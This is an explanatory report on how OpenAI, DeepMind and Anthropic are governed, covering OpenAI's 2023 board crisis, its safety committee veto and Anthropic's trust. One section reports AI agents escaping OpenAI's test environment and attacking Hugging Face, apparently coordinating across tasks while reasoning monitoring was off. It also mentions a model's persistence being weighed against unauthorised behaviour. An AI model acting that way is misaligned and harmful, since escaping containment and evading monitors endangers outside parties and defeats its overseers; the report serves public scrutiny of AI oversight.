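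In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argued more broadly that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to future profits. He valued its control of the company separately, at 20% to 40% of the company, according to Obsolete. The nonprofit kept some of that control, so it should not have received the full price for it. His claim about future profits is harder to dismiss, but it also depends on the undisclosed value of C.

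OpenAI replies that independent financial advisers helped the nonprofit's directors, who approved the terms unanimously. Nearly all of those directors also joined the new company's board. Public Citizen wanted the payment to go to independent charities instead, because it expected the foundation to spend the money in ways that helped the company. Paying independent charities would have separated the money from the company's interests, but left the foundation with less to spend on supervising the company's safety.

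### Incentives to move quickly

Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. The nonprofit's directors choose the members of the committee that can halt a model for safety reasons. If a long pause kept the share price below ten times its starting level in 2040, the nonprofit could lose shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

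The terms reduce this problem somewhat. The warrant depends on the price when it expires, so the foundation gains nothing extra if the company reaches the target in 2030 instead of 2039. An early delay of a few months would matter little if the company recovered. The pressure would be greatest in the late 2030s if the price were close to the target.

The 26% stake may have a larger effect on everyday decisions, because its value changes with the company's prospects. Suppose a safety delay would reduce the company's eventual payout from $200 billion to $150 billion. Under the old terms, with caps totalling $250 billion, the nonprofit would have received no excess profit either way, so the delay would have cost it almost nothing. Under the new terms, it would lose $13 billion. If payouts had already passed the caps, the nonprofit would have lost the whole $50 billion under the old terms. But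 OpenAI never reached that point, so while the caps lasted, the nonprofit's directors could slow the company down at very little cost to the charity.

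## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could also dismiss the company's chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman. No other nonprofit board has used full legal control over a leading AI company against its managers. Altman returned to the job within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

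### The board's powers and members

No shareholder could vote OpenAI's directors out. *Non-profit motives*, an article written during the crisis, explains that a majority of directors could add or remove board members and that the board answered only to itself. Investors and employees had accepted this in writing. Their contracts with OpenAI opened with a notice, in a large purple box, that the mission came before profit.

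At the start of November the board had six members. Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever all worked at OpenAI. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. None of the outsiders held shares in OpenAI. They needed one more vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever voted with them.

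Much of the evidence about what followed comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so it did not resolve the witnesses' conflicting accounts. Some witnesses also had a stake in the outcome. Microsoft was a defendant, and in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (October 2025), Sutskever says that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that the company was probably paying his lawyers.

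### Why the directors lost trust in Altman

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Other complaints concerned safety checks. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the board in late 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also did not mention that Microsoft had run a trial of GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund, though he said he did not profit from it.

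Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave Sutskever screenshots of messages that she thought showed Altman misleading his colleagues. At the outside directors' request, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He sent it only to those directors, in a form that would disappear, because he expected Altman to stop the discussions if he heard about them. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but he considered it feasible only after several directors had left the board.

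Toner and Altman were also in conflict. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic, and Sutskever thought publishing it was close to improper for an OpenAI director. Altman then told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that the director denied suggesting this.

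### From dismissal to reinstatement

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday. It said it had dismissed him because he was not "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). Altman testified that he had warned the directors that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos (Lopatto, 2026). The board also removed Brockman as chairman. It expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned within hours. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had received no warning.

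By Saturday, Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company that could employ OpenAI's staff, and investors were pressing for Altman's return. Meanwhile, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the merger and later recalled that Toner was the most supportive. Toner testified that it was worth considering among several difficult options. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

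On Sunday, after a weekend of negotiations with Altman, the directors said they stood by their decision. They replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group.

On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless every director resigned and Altman returned. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. Murati was the first signatory. Sutskever also signed, four days after signing Altman's dismissal.

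On 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

The directors could still use their legal powers to bargain. The staff had demanded that all of them resign, yet D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman and Brockman did not return to the board at first, and the new directors commissioned an outside review of the affair. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, when the review ended.

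### Staff who could leave together

The three outside directors still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides. They could have kept Shear in the job, but 97% of the staff were threatening to leave, and he might have been left with almost no employees. California, where OpenAI is based, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Sworn testimony supports the view that this threat was the deciding factor in Altman's return. Sutskever said he voted to bring Altman back because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). In his deposition, he said he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

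The timing also fits this account. Early on Monday, Murati texted Altman that the staff's letter would not matter because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". The directors gave in the next day, after almost everyone had signed.

Employees also had a large financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead in early 2024, after Altman had returned.

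The share sale's influence is harder to judge. In the letter, employees criticized the directors' competence and their handling of Altman's dismissal, and many probably meant it. Loyalty to Altman, fear for the company and the prospect of a payout were also reasons to sign. Some may have signed because their colleagues had. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his own shares, but his lawyer would not let him say what they were worth.

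Investors had more obviously financial motives. Fortune (2023) reported that the venture capital firms could lose their whole investment if Altman and his team moved to Microsoft and, citing an unnamed source, that one of the firms had helped draft the staff's letter. The investors had no votes to use against the board, so their best hope was to help the employees organise.

### Microsoft's offer

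Microsoft made the employees' threat much more credible. They wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The next day, Microsoft's technology chief promised to match their pay. Nadella later testified that hiring Altman and many of his colleagues on equivalent terms could have cost nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reported. Shared equally among all 770 employees, that would be about $32 million each, although senior staff would have received far more.

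The offer also weakened the directors' strongest reason for holding out. When executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible position for a charity that existed to make AI safe. If the staff had scattered among many employers, the collapse might have slowed the development of a dangerous technology. But if they moved to Microsoft together, they would continue the same work for a company with no charitable purpose, outside the nonprofit's control.

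Toner testified at the trial that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission and gave Altman far more power to demand his job back, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Toner had an interest in explaining why she gave way, but her account is consistent with the order of events and with Nadella's description of his plans.

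The plan was more practical because Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology short of AGI, so the new group would not have had to start from nothing. In a podcast interview during the crisis, Nadella said Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He explained at the trial that "below" meant the computers on which OpenAI ran its models and "above" meant Microsoft's own products. He said he had been trying to reassure customers that the technology would survive even if OpenAI did not.

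Computing power is the least well documented part of Microsoft's leverage. Forbes reported that weekend that some investors wanted Microsoft to withhold OpenAI's computing credits, but there is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to do so. Even without a threat, the directors could see the risk, since OpenAI could not have moved ChatGPT to another supplier in a few days. As a charity that no longer sold products, OpenAI could have managed with much less computing power. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that massive computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

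Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Nadella testified that Microsoft had outsourced much of its core AI development to OpenAI, GeekWire reported. He also feared that Altman's team would start its own company or join Google or Musk's xAI. Microsoft would probably have preferred to keep OpenAI intact, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Microsoft had signalled it would not oppose Altman's return. A stronger board might have used Microsoft's dependence to get better terms.

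#### Microsoft's say over the new directors

Nadella had no formal right to choose OpenAI's directors, but Altman and others asked for his opinion. He objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested 13 or 14 other people. The board chose none of them at first, but one, the former Gates Foundation chief Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined in March 2024.

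The outgoing directors appointed the new board and could have ignored Nadella, so Musk's lawyers overstated Microsoft's role when they argued that it had in effect picked the charity's board. But Nadella's reasons for objecting were about Microsoft's business, and he testified that he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". He wanted directors who would keep OpenAI stable, which takes different skills from knowing when to stop a dangerous project.

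### Reasons that nobody outside could judge

The board's short statement left employees, customers and Microsoft to guess what Altman had done. Nadella testified that he asked the directors for specifics and never got a clear answer, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear, the board's own choice of chief executive, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

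The directors could also have gathered stronger evidence. Much of what they had came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her accounts with the people they concerned. He no longer knew, for example, whether Altman had tried to avoid a safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model, as Sutskever's memo alleged. The directors had not heard Altman's side or looked at his personnel file. Sutskever blamed the rush on their inexperience.

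Murati could have made the decision more credible, since the staff knew her and she had supplied many of the complaints about Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her testimony that Altman said opposite things to different people. But Toner testified that Murati never told her team about her part in the dismissal. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors had appointed Murati without making sure she would defend their decision.

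If the directors had given better reasons for the dismissal, the staff might have been divided, and every employee who stayed would have weakened the threat to leave. Better reasons would not have changed the share sale or Microsoft's offer. The directors' silence probably explains why opposition was almost unanimous, but the opposition succeeded because employees could leave together.

### A safety decision or a dispute about candour

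For the new board's review, the law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Many people, by contrast, saw the episode as a safety decision that financial pressure overturned. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company.

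OpenAI did not publish the full report. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so they had reason to want the matter closed. Still, the central finding is consistent with much of the later testimony. Murati said her concerns were entirely about management. McCauley described a culture of lying that had spread from Altman to other employees. No witness is on record saying the board dismissed Altman to stop a particular model.

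The former directors saw candour and safety as connected. Toner complained about Altman's resistance to oversight, and some of the alleged misstatements concerned safety approvals. Sutskever wrote in his memo that the environment Altman had created was "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". In a 2024 article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley concluded from their experience that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit.

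Their argument is persuasive, because part-time directors learn about safety tests mainly from the chief executive and cannot supervise what he hides from them. But the directors never told the staff to choose between a safer product and a more profitable one. Money and the fear of losing the company better explain Altman's return than his dismissal.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

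The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sought the kind of legal independence that OpenAI's board already had. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, and the founders negotiated for more autonomy over the following years. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one proposal would have given DeepMind a legal structure used by nonprofits, because its leaders thought that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google had ended the talks that spring.

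DeepMind's researchers were scarce and valuable, which gave the founders some leverage, but Google owned the company and paid for it. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. An independent DeepMind would have needed money and computing power from elsewhere, since Google had little reason to provide both while giving up control. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its own AI research group.

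DeepMind's founders might have got better terms before the sale, when Google still needed their consent. Afterwards, they were asking Google to give away part of its property. OpenAI's directors had the legal control that DeepMind's founders wanted, but they too relied on a large technology company to keep the laboratory running.

### Running the company the next day

A board can use its right to dismiss a chief executive effectively only if it can keep the organisation running afterwards. OpenAI's directors needed a replacement whom the staff would follow, enough employees to keep the products working, and a supplier of computing power, but they had secured none of these before they acted. When the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board in 2025, it had a new chair ready, the company was profitable, and no competitor was offering to hire the whole workforce.

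The directors could have improved their chances by winning Murati's public support first, checking the memo and preparing an account of their reasons for staff to read on the day. A nonprofit can also ask a major partner to promise not to recruit its staff as a group, although competition law limits such agreements. A second computing supplier would also help. Each of these steps takes time or money, and consulting more people would have increased the risk that Altman found out.

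OpenAI's board might find it easier to delay one model by three months than to remove a popular chief executive, because employees would have much less reason to resign over a delay. But if the chief executive ignored such an order, the directors would again have to decide whether they could run the company without him.

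## OpenAI's special shares and safety veto since October 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated OpenAI's restructuring and negotiated over it for more than a year. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose the revised plan in return for about twenty commitments. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded these in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same terms. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety and used charitable assets for their intended purpose (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

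The OpenAI Foundation no longer manages the business. It chooses the company's directors and can block a model's release through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Certain changes to the company also require its approval.

### The right to choose the directors

The foundation holds the company's Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also dismiss them. This stock is separate from the foundation's ordinary shares, which made up 26% of the company in October 2025. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. Bracy and co-author Orson Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups.

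Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they can remove them by a two-thirds vote. According to Not For Private Gain, they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the removal needs about 90% of all the other shares, so it would fail without the support of Microsoft, which holds about 27%. If the foundation sold its ordinary shares, other investors could reach two thirds without Microsoft. Selling would therefore weaken the foundation's control over the board even if it kept the Class N stock.

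The company's board had nine members in September 2026, so hostile shareholders could remove three a year. The foundation, not investors, would choose the replacements. But a director might hesitate to make an expensive decision if they expected to lose their seat over it.

The company also needs the foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- amend the mission in its charter, or its governance guidelines
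- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for some acquisitions
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N stock

These approvals close some obvious ways around the foundation's control. For example, the company would need the foundation's consent to sell its models to a new business that the foundation doesn't control.

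The foundation keeps its rights to appoint directors and approve these changes only while it holds the Class N stock, and the memorandum does not prevent its board from giving up that stock. A majority of the board could therefore end most of the foundation's formal control in a single decision, though the directors would have to show that doing so served the mission, and an attorney general could challenge them in court.

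### What the safety veto covers

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission, but OpenAI's charter requires them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. If a two-month delay would make a model safer but cost the company $500 million, the directors may not count that sum as a loss to shareholders. They could count a gain of the same size as a reason to put more advertising in ChatGPT.

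Directors could still argue that the money serves the mission, as OpenAI did when it defended removing the profit caps. A director who believes this can oppose a delay without mentioning shareholders. The rule excludes profit as a reason in itself, but it does little to restrain directors who sincerely believe that OpenAI must stay ahead for humanity's sake.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the foundation's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all of its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. Under the memorandum, the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.

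This veto is harder to remove than an ordinary board policy. Under the memorandum, the SSC keeps its power to halt releases, and the foundation must warn California before materially changing the committee's authority. Neither OpenAI nor the attorney general can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court decides disputes about it.

The scope of the veto is much less clear. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, or explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. In its later review, Not For Private Gain (2026) asks whether the committee had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If the company alone decides which matters reach the committee,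 it can avoid the veto by classifying a decision as commercial.

The agreements also require the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, a set of principles from 2018, and to use it in carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI would give up more by keeping this promise than by keeping any other it has made, but Not For Private Gain notes that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind the company in the same way as the mission-only rule.

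### Free access and 21 days' notice

The company must give the foundation the staff, research, models and intellectual property it reasonably needs for its mission, without payment. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The foundation's access to intellectual property must preserve that property's value, so it probably could not publish a model's code. But the SSC could ask for engineers and computing power to test a model independently of the team that built it.

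There is no public sign that the committee has done this. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give grants and run its operations. By September it had no chief executive and no known staff for overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this leaves out half the foundation's job. The memorandum obliges the company to provide what the foundation reasonably needs. EyesOnOpenAI's *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) goes further than Not For Private Gain and wrongly treats the memorandum as requiring the foundation to staff the SSC properly. If the committee lacks staff, the foundation's directors may not have asked the company for any.

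The foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or a reduction in the rights of the Class N stock. California must also receive notice before either headquarters leaves the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review a proposed change at the foundation's expense. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but does not give it the right to refuse the change. The list of changes that require notice does not mention the foundation voluntarily giving up its Class N stock, although the attorney general could argue that this would be a change of control.

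### Nine directors on both boards

Until September 2026, Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC, was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. In July the foundation appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. They run Nubank and BNY, two financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". The agreements had given OpenAI until late October to appoint a second director who served only the foundation.

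The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI made it for publicity after the Hugging Face incident. The timing makes that plausible, but OpenAI could have met the same requirement by appointing someone much less likely to object to a release. Christiano and Kolter are the only possible SSC members without a seat on the company's board. They may have real influence on a small committee, even though the full board could easily outvote them.

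The overlap matters more for the foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors. Nine of the eleven people who would vote on a dismissal are company directors, so they would be judging their own work or that of close colleagues. Overlap has an advantage, since directors who sit on both boards should know more about the company than the outsiders who dismissed Altman in 2023. But the SSC chair already receives the company board's information without sitting on it, so the foundation could get much of this benefit even if more of its directors served only on its own board.

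Several directors also have business interests in OpenAI's success. Not For Private Gain found commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among six of the ten directors who served before Christiano arrived. Taylor, for example, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that about two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held shares. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide whether a director's outside interests matter.

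Outsiders can check only some of the other commitments. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's review of September 2026.

| Commitment | What was publicly known |
|---|---|
| Company's mission identical to the foundation's | No change since the restructuring |
| Audit, pay and nominating committees made up of independent directors | No confirmation that they existed |
| Annual public report on progress towards the mission | Not yet published; the first was due soon |
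| Regular meetings with the attorneys general | Nothing about how often they took place or what they covered |
| Annual training for directors who sit on both boards | No confirmation that it had taken place |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | No known change that would have required it |

### Two delays without dates

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had resisted.

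Kolter's account is the best public evidence that a nonprofit body has slowed a leading AI company for safety reasons, but it does not establish which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the delays cost, so it gives little basis for judging the veto's strength. The SSC had its powers before the restructuring, so one or both delays may have come before October 2025. Evidence of an active safety committee also helped OpenAI defend itself against the claim that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they were willing to accept.

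The clearest public delay came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at the company, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

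There is no public evidence that the SSC ordered this delay. Managers may have expected the committee to object, or they may have had their own reasons. The announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, while the whole industry was under pressure over safety. Holding back a finished model probably cost OpenAI some revenue, but the decision is clearer evidence of restraint by the company's staff than of the foundation's power.

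### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team had an early warning in May, when it noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with one another, but it did not understand why this mattered. In late June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to its tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". OpenAI later acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning had not run on those tests.

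The power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had not released these models. The SSC also oversees how the company develops models, so it could have demanded safer testing. But it would have needed to know about the earlier problems, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told it. The directors who dismissed Altman had faced the same difficulty when they relied on him for information about GPT-4's safety approvals.

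OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. In August the company paused many training and testing jobs until they met stricter security rules, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

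The pause slowed OpenAI somewhat and showed how unfinished the company's rules were. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025 and had left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update. *Not For Private Gain* criticises OpenAI for working out those safeguards only when it already had such a model. The SSC's power to go beyond the company's thresholds is particularly important here because the written policy gives little guidance.

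OpenAI had also published a narrower policy in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. California can fine OpenAI for breaking this policy, but the policy mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In February, OpenAI had disputed a similar claim by the group about an earlier model.

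California's attorney general investigated the Hugging Face incident and sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of endangering the public (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the foundation as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight in an environment they could exploit. These claims remain unproven. If the foundation has to answer for the company's testing, its directors will have a stronger reason to hire staff who can monitor that testing.

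The day before the lawsuit made the news, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In the pilot, four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. Their findings could give the SSC information that doesn't come from the managers it oversees.

### The mission wording and the safety teams

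EyesOnOpenAI also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. In its tax filing for 2023, the nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". In its filing for 2024, it dropped "safely" and described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

This change probably has little legal effect. The foundation's certificate of incorporation defines its purpose, and the memorandum left that purpose unchanged. The new wording on the tax form is also close to that of the 2018 Charter, and in the same filing OpenAI still listed AI safety research among the work it had supported. But the shorter wording does matter on safety issues, where the company's directors may consider only the mission. A mission that does not mention safety leaves them more room to argue that a fast release benefits humanity. Delaware's attorney general has described the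 mission as including safe development, which would help her office oppose that argument.

The *OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. It presents all four as closures since the restructuring, but OpenAI closed the first two in 2024. The closure of the Preparedness team is more troubling because it came shortly before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's head of safety systems also announced his departure that month. Companies often move such work to other teams, so a closure does not prove that less of it gets done. The agreements do not require the company to keep any particular safety team, and the SSC would have to use its general powers to object to a closure.

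### The planned share listing

In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed the document required to sell shares to the public. It said it had not decided when to list and that staying private had advantages (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Within days, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and the protection of children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In August OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner.

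OpenAI has not made the filing public, so investors have no official account of how the foundation's control would work after a listing. American rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before marketing its shares to investors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm before then that the Class N stock and the SSC's contract will remain in place after the listing. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the federal securities regulator to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses how the foundation's powers could affect shareholders.

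The foundation could keep control of OpenAI after a listing. Hershey has long been a public company controlled by a school's trust. The changes that require the foundation's approval or notice to California do not explicitly include selling ordinary shares. But such a sale would dilute the foundation's stake, making it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. Not For Private Gain estimates that the stake may already have fallen to 22.3% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If so, a motion to remove directors would need about 86% of the other shares, down from 90%.

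OpenAI's need for money is a greater threat to the foundation's powers than dilution. An analyst quoted by Fortune said the company had few places other than the stock market to raise capital. Investors pressed for an end to the profit caps, and they could also press the foundation to surrender its Class N stock, although there is no public evidence that they have done so. A frank warning in the prospectus would make it harder for new shareholders to claim that OpenAI had misled them, but it would not stop them from applying pressure, just as the notice in earlier investors' contracts did not stop those investors in 2023.

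## Anthropic's trust with power to elect directors

No charity controls Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 as a largely ordinary investor-owned company, and it owns its models and other intellectual property. Like OpenAI's operating company, it is a PBC, whose directors have a duty to balance profit with the public benefit. To give that duty some force, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small group of people with no financial stake in the company who elect a majority of its directors. The trust is the main alternative to charity control among the leading AI companies. It now has to work under stock market pressure, because Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*).

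When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that directors have a strong incentive to put shareholders first, because shareholders elect them, can sue them, and often pay them in stock. But an accident with a powerful AI model, it said, could hurt people who hold no stock and have no contract with the company. PBC law lets directors consider those people but doesn't make directors answer to anyone on their behalf. Anthropic expected the trust to stay out of everyday business and focus on rare, extreme decisions, such as whether to check a model carefully for catastrophic risks or rush to be first to market.

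### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, such as a child who will inherit it, and those people can sue if the trustees neglect their duty. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows, and its trustees serve a stated purpose instead. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that the trust's purpose mirrors Anthropic's own. The trustees must see that the company combines profit with its mission and with the interests of people it affects. They therefore have to give profit some weight even on questions of safety, where the directors of OpenAI's company may consider only the mission.

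The trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so the trust agreement had to name someone who could enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, the agreement names the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. It does not name members of the public, although the trust exists largely for their sake.

The trust has seats for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says they must notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board before choosing one. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, is to sit on that committee. The trustees have to consider the company's views about a candidate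 but don't have to follow them.

### Empty seats on the board and the trust

Anthropic included an early version of the trust in its 2021 investment documents, but it did not plan for the trust to elect a director until 2023. The charter then let the trust elect one of the board's five directors, later two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

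The trust was slow to use these rights. It appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. The Longterm Wiki dates the final stage of the phase-in to November 2024, but at the end of 2025 the trust had filled only two of the five seats.

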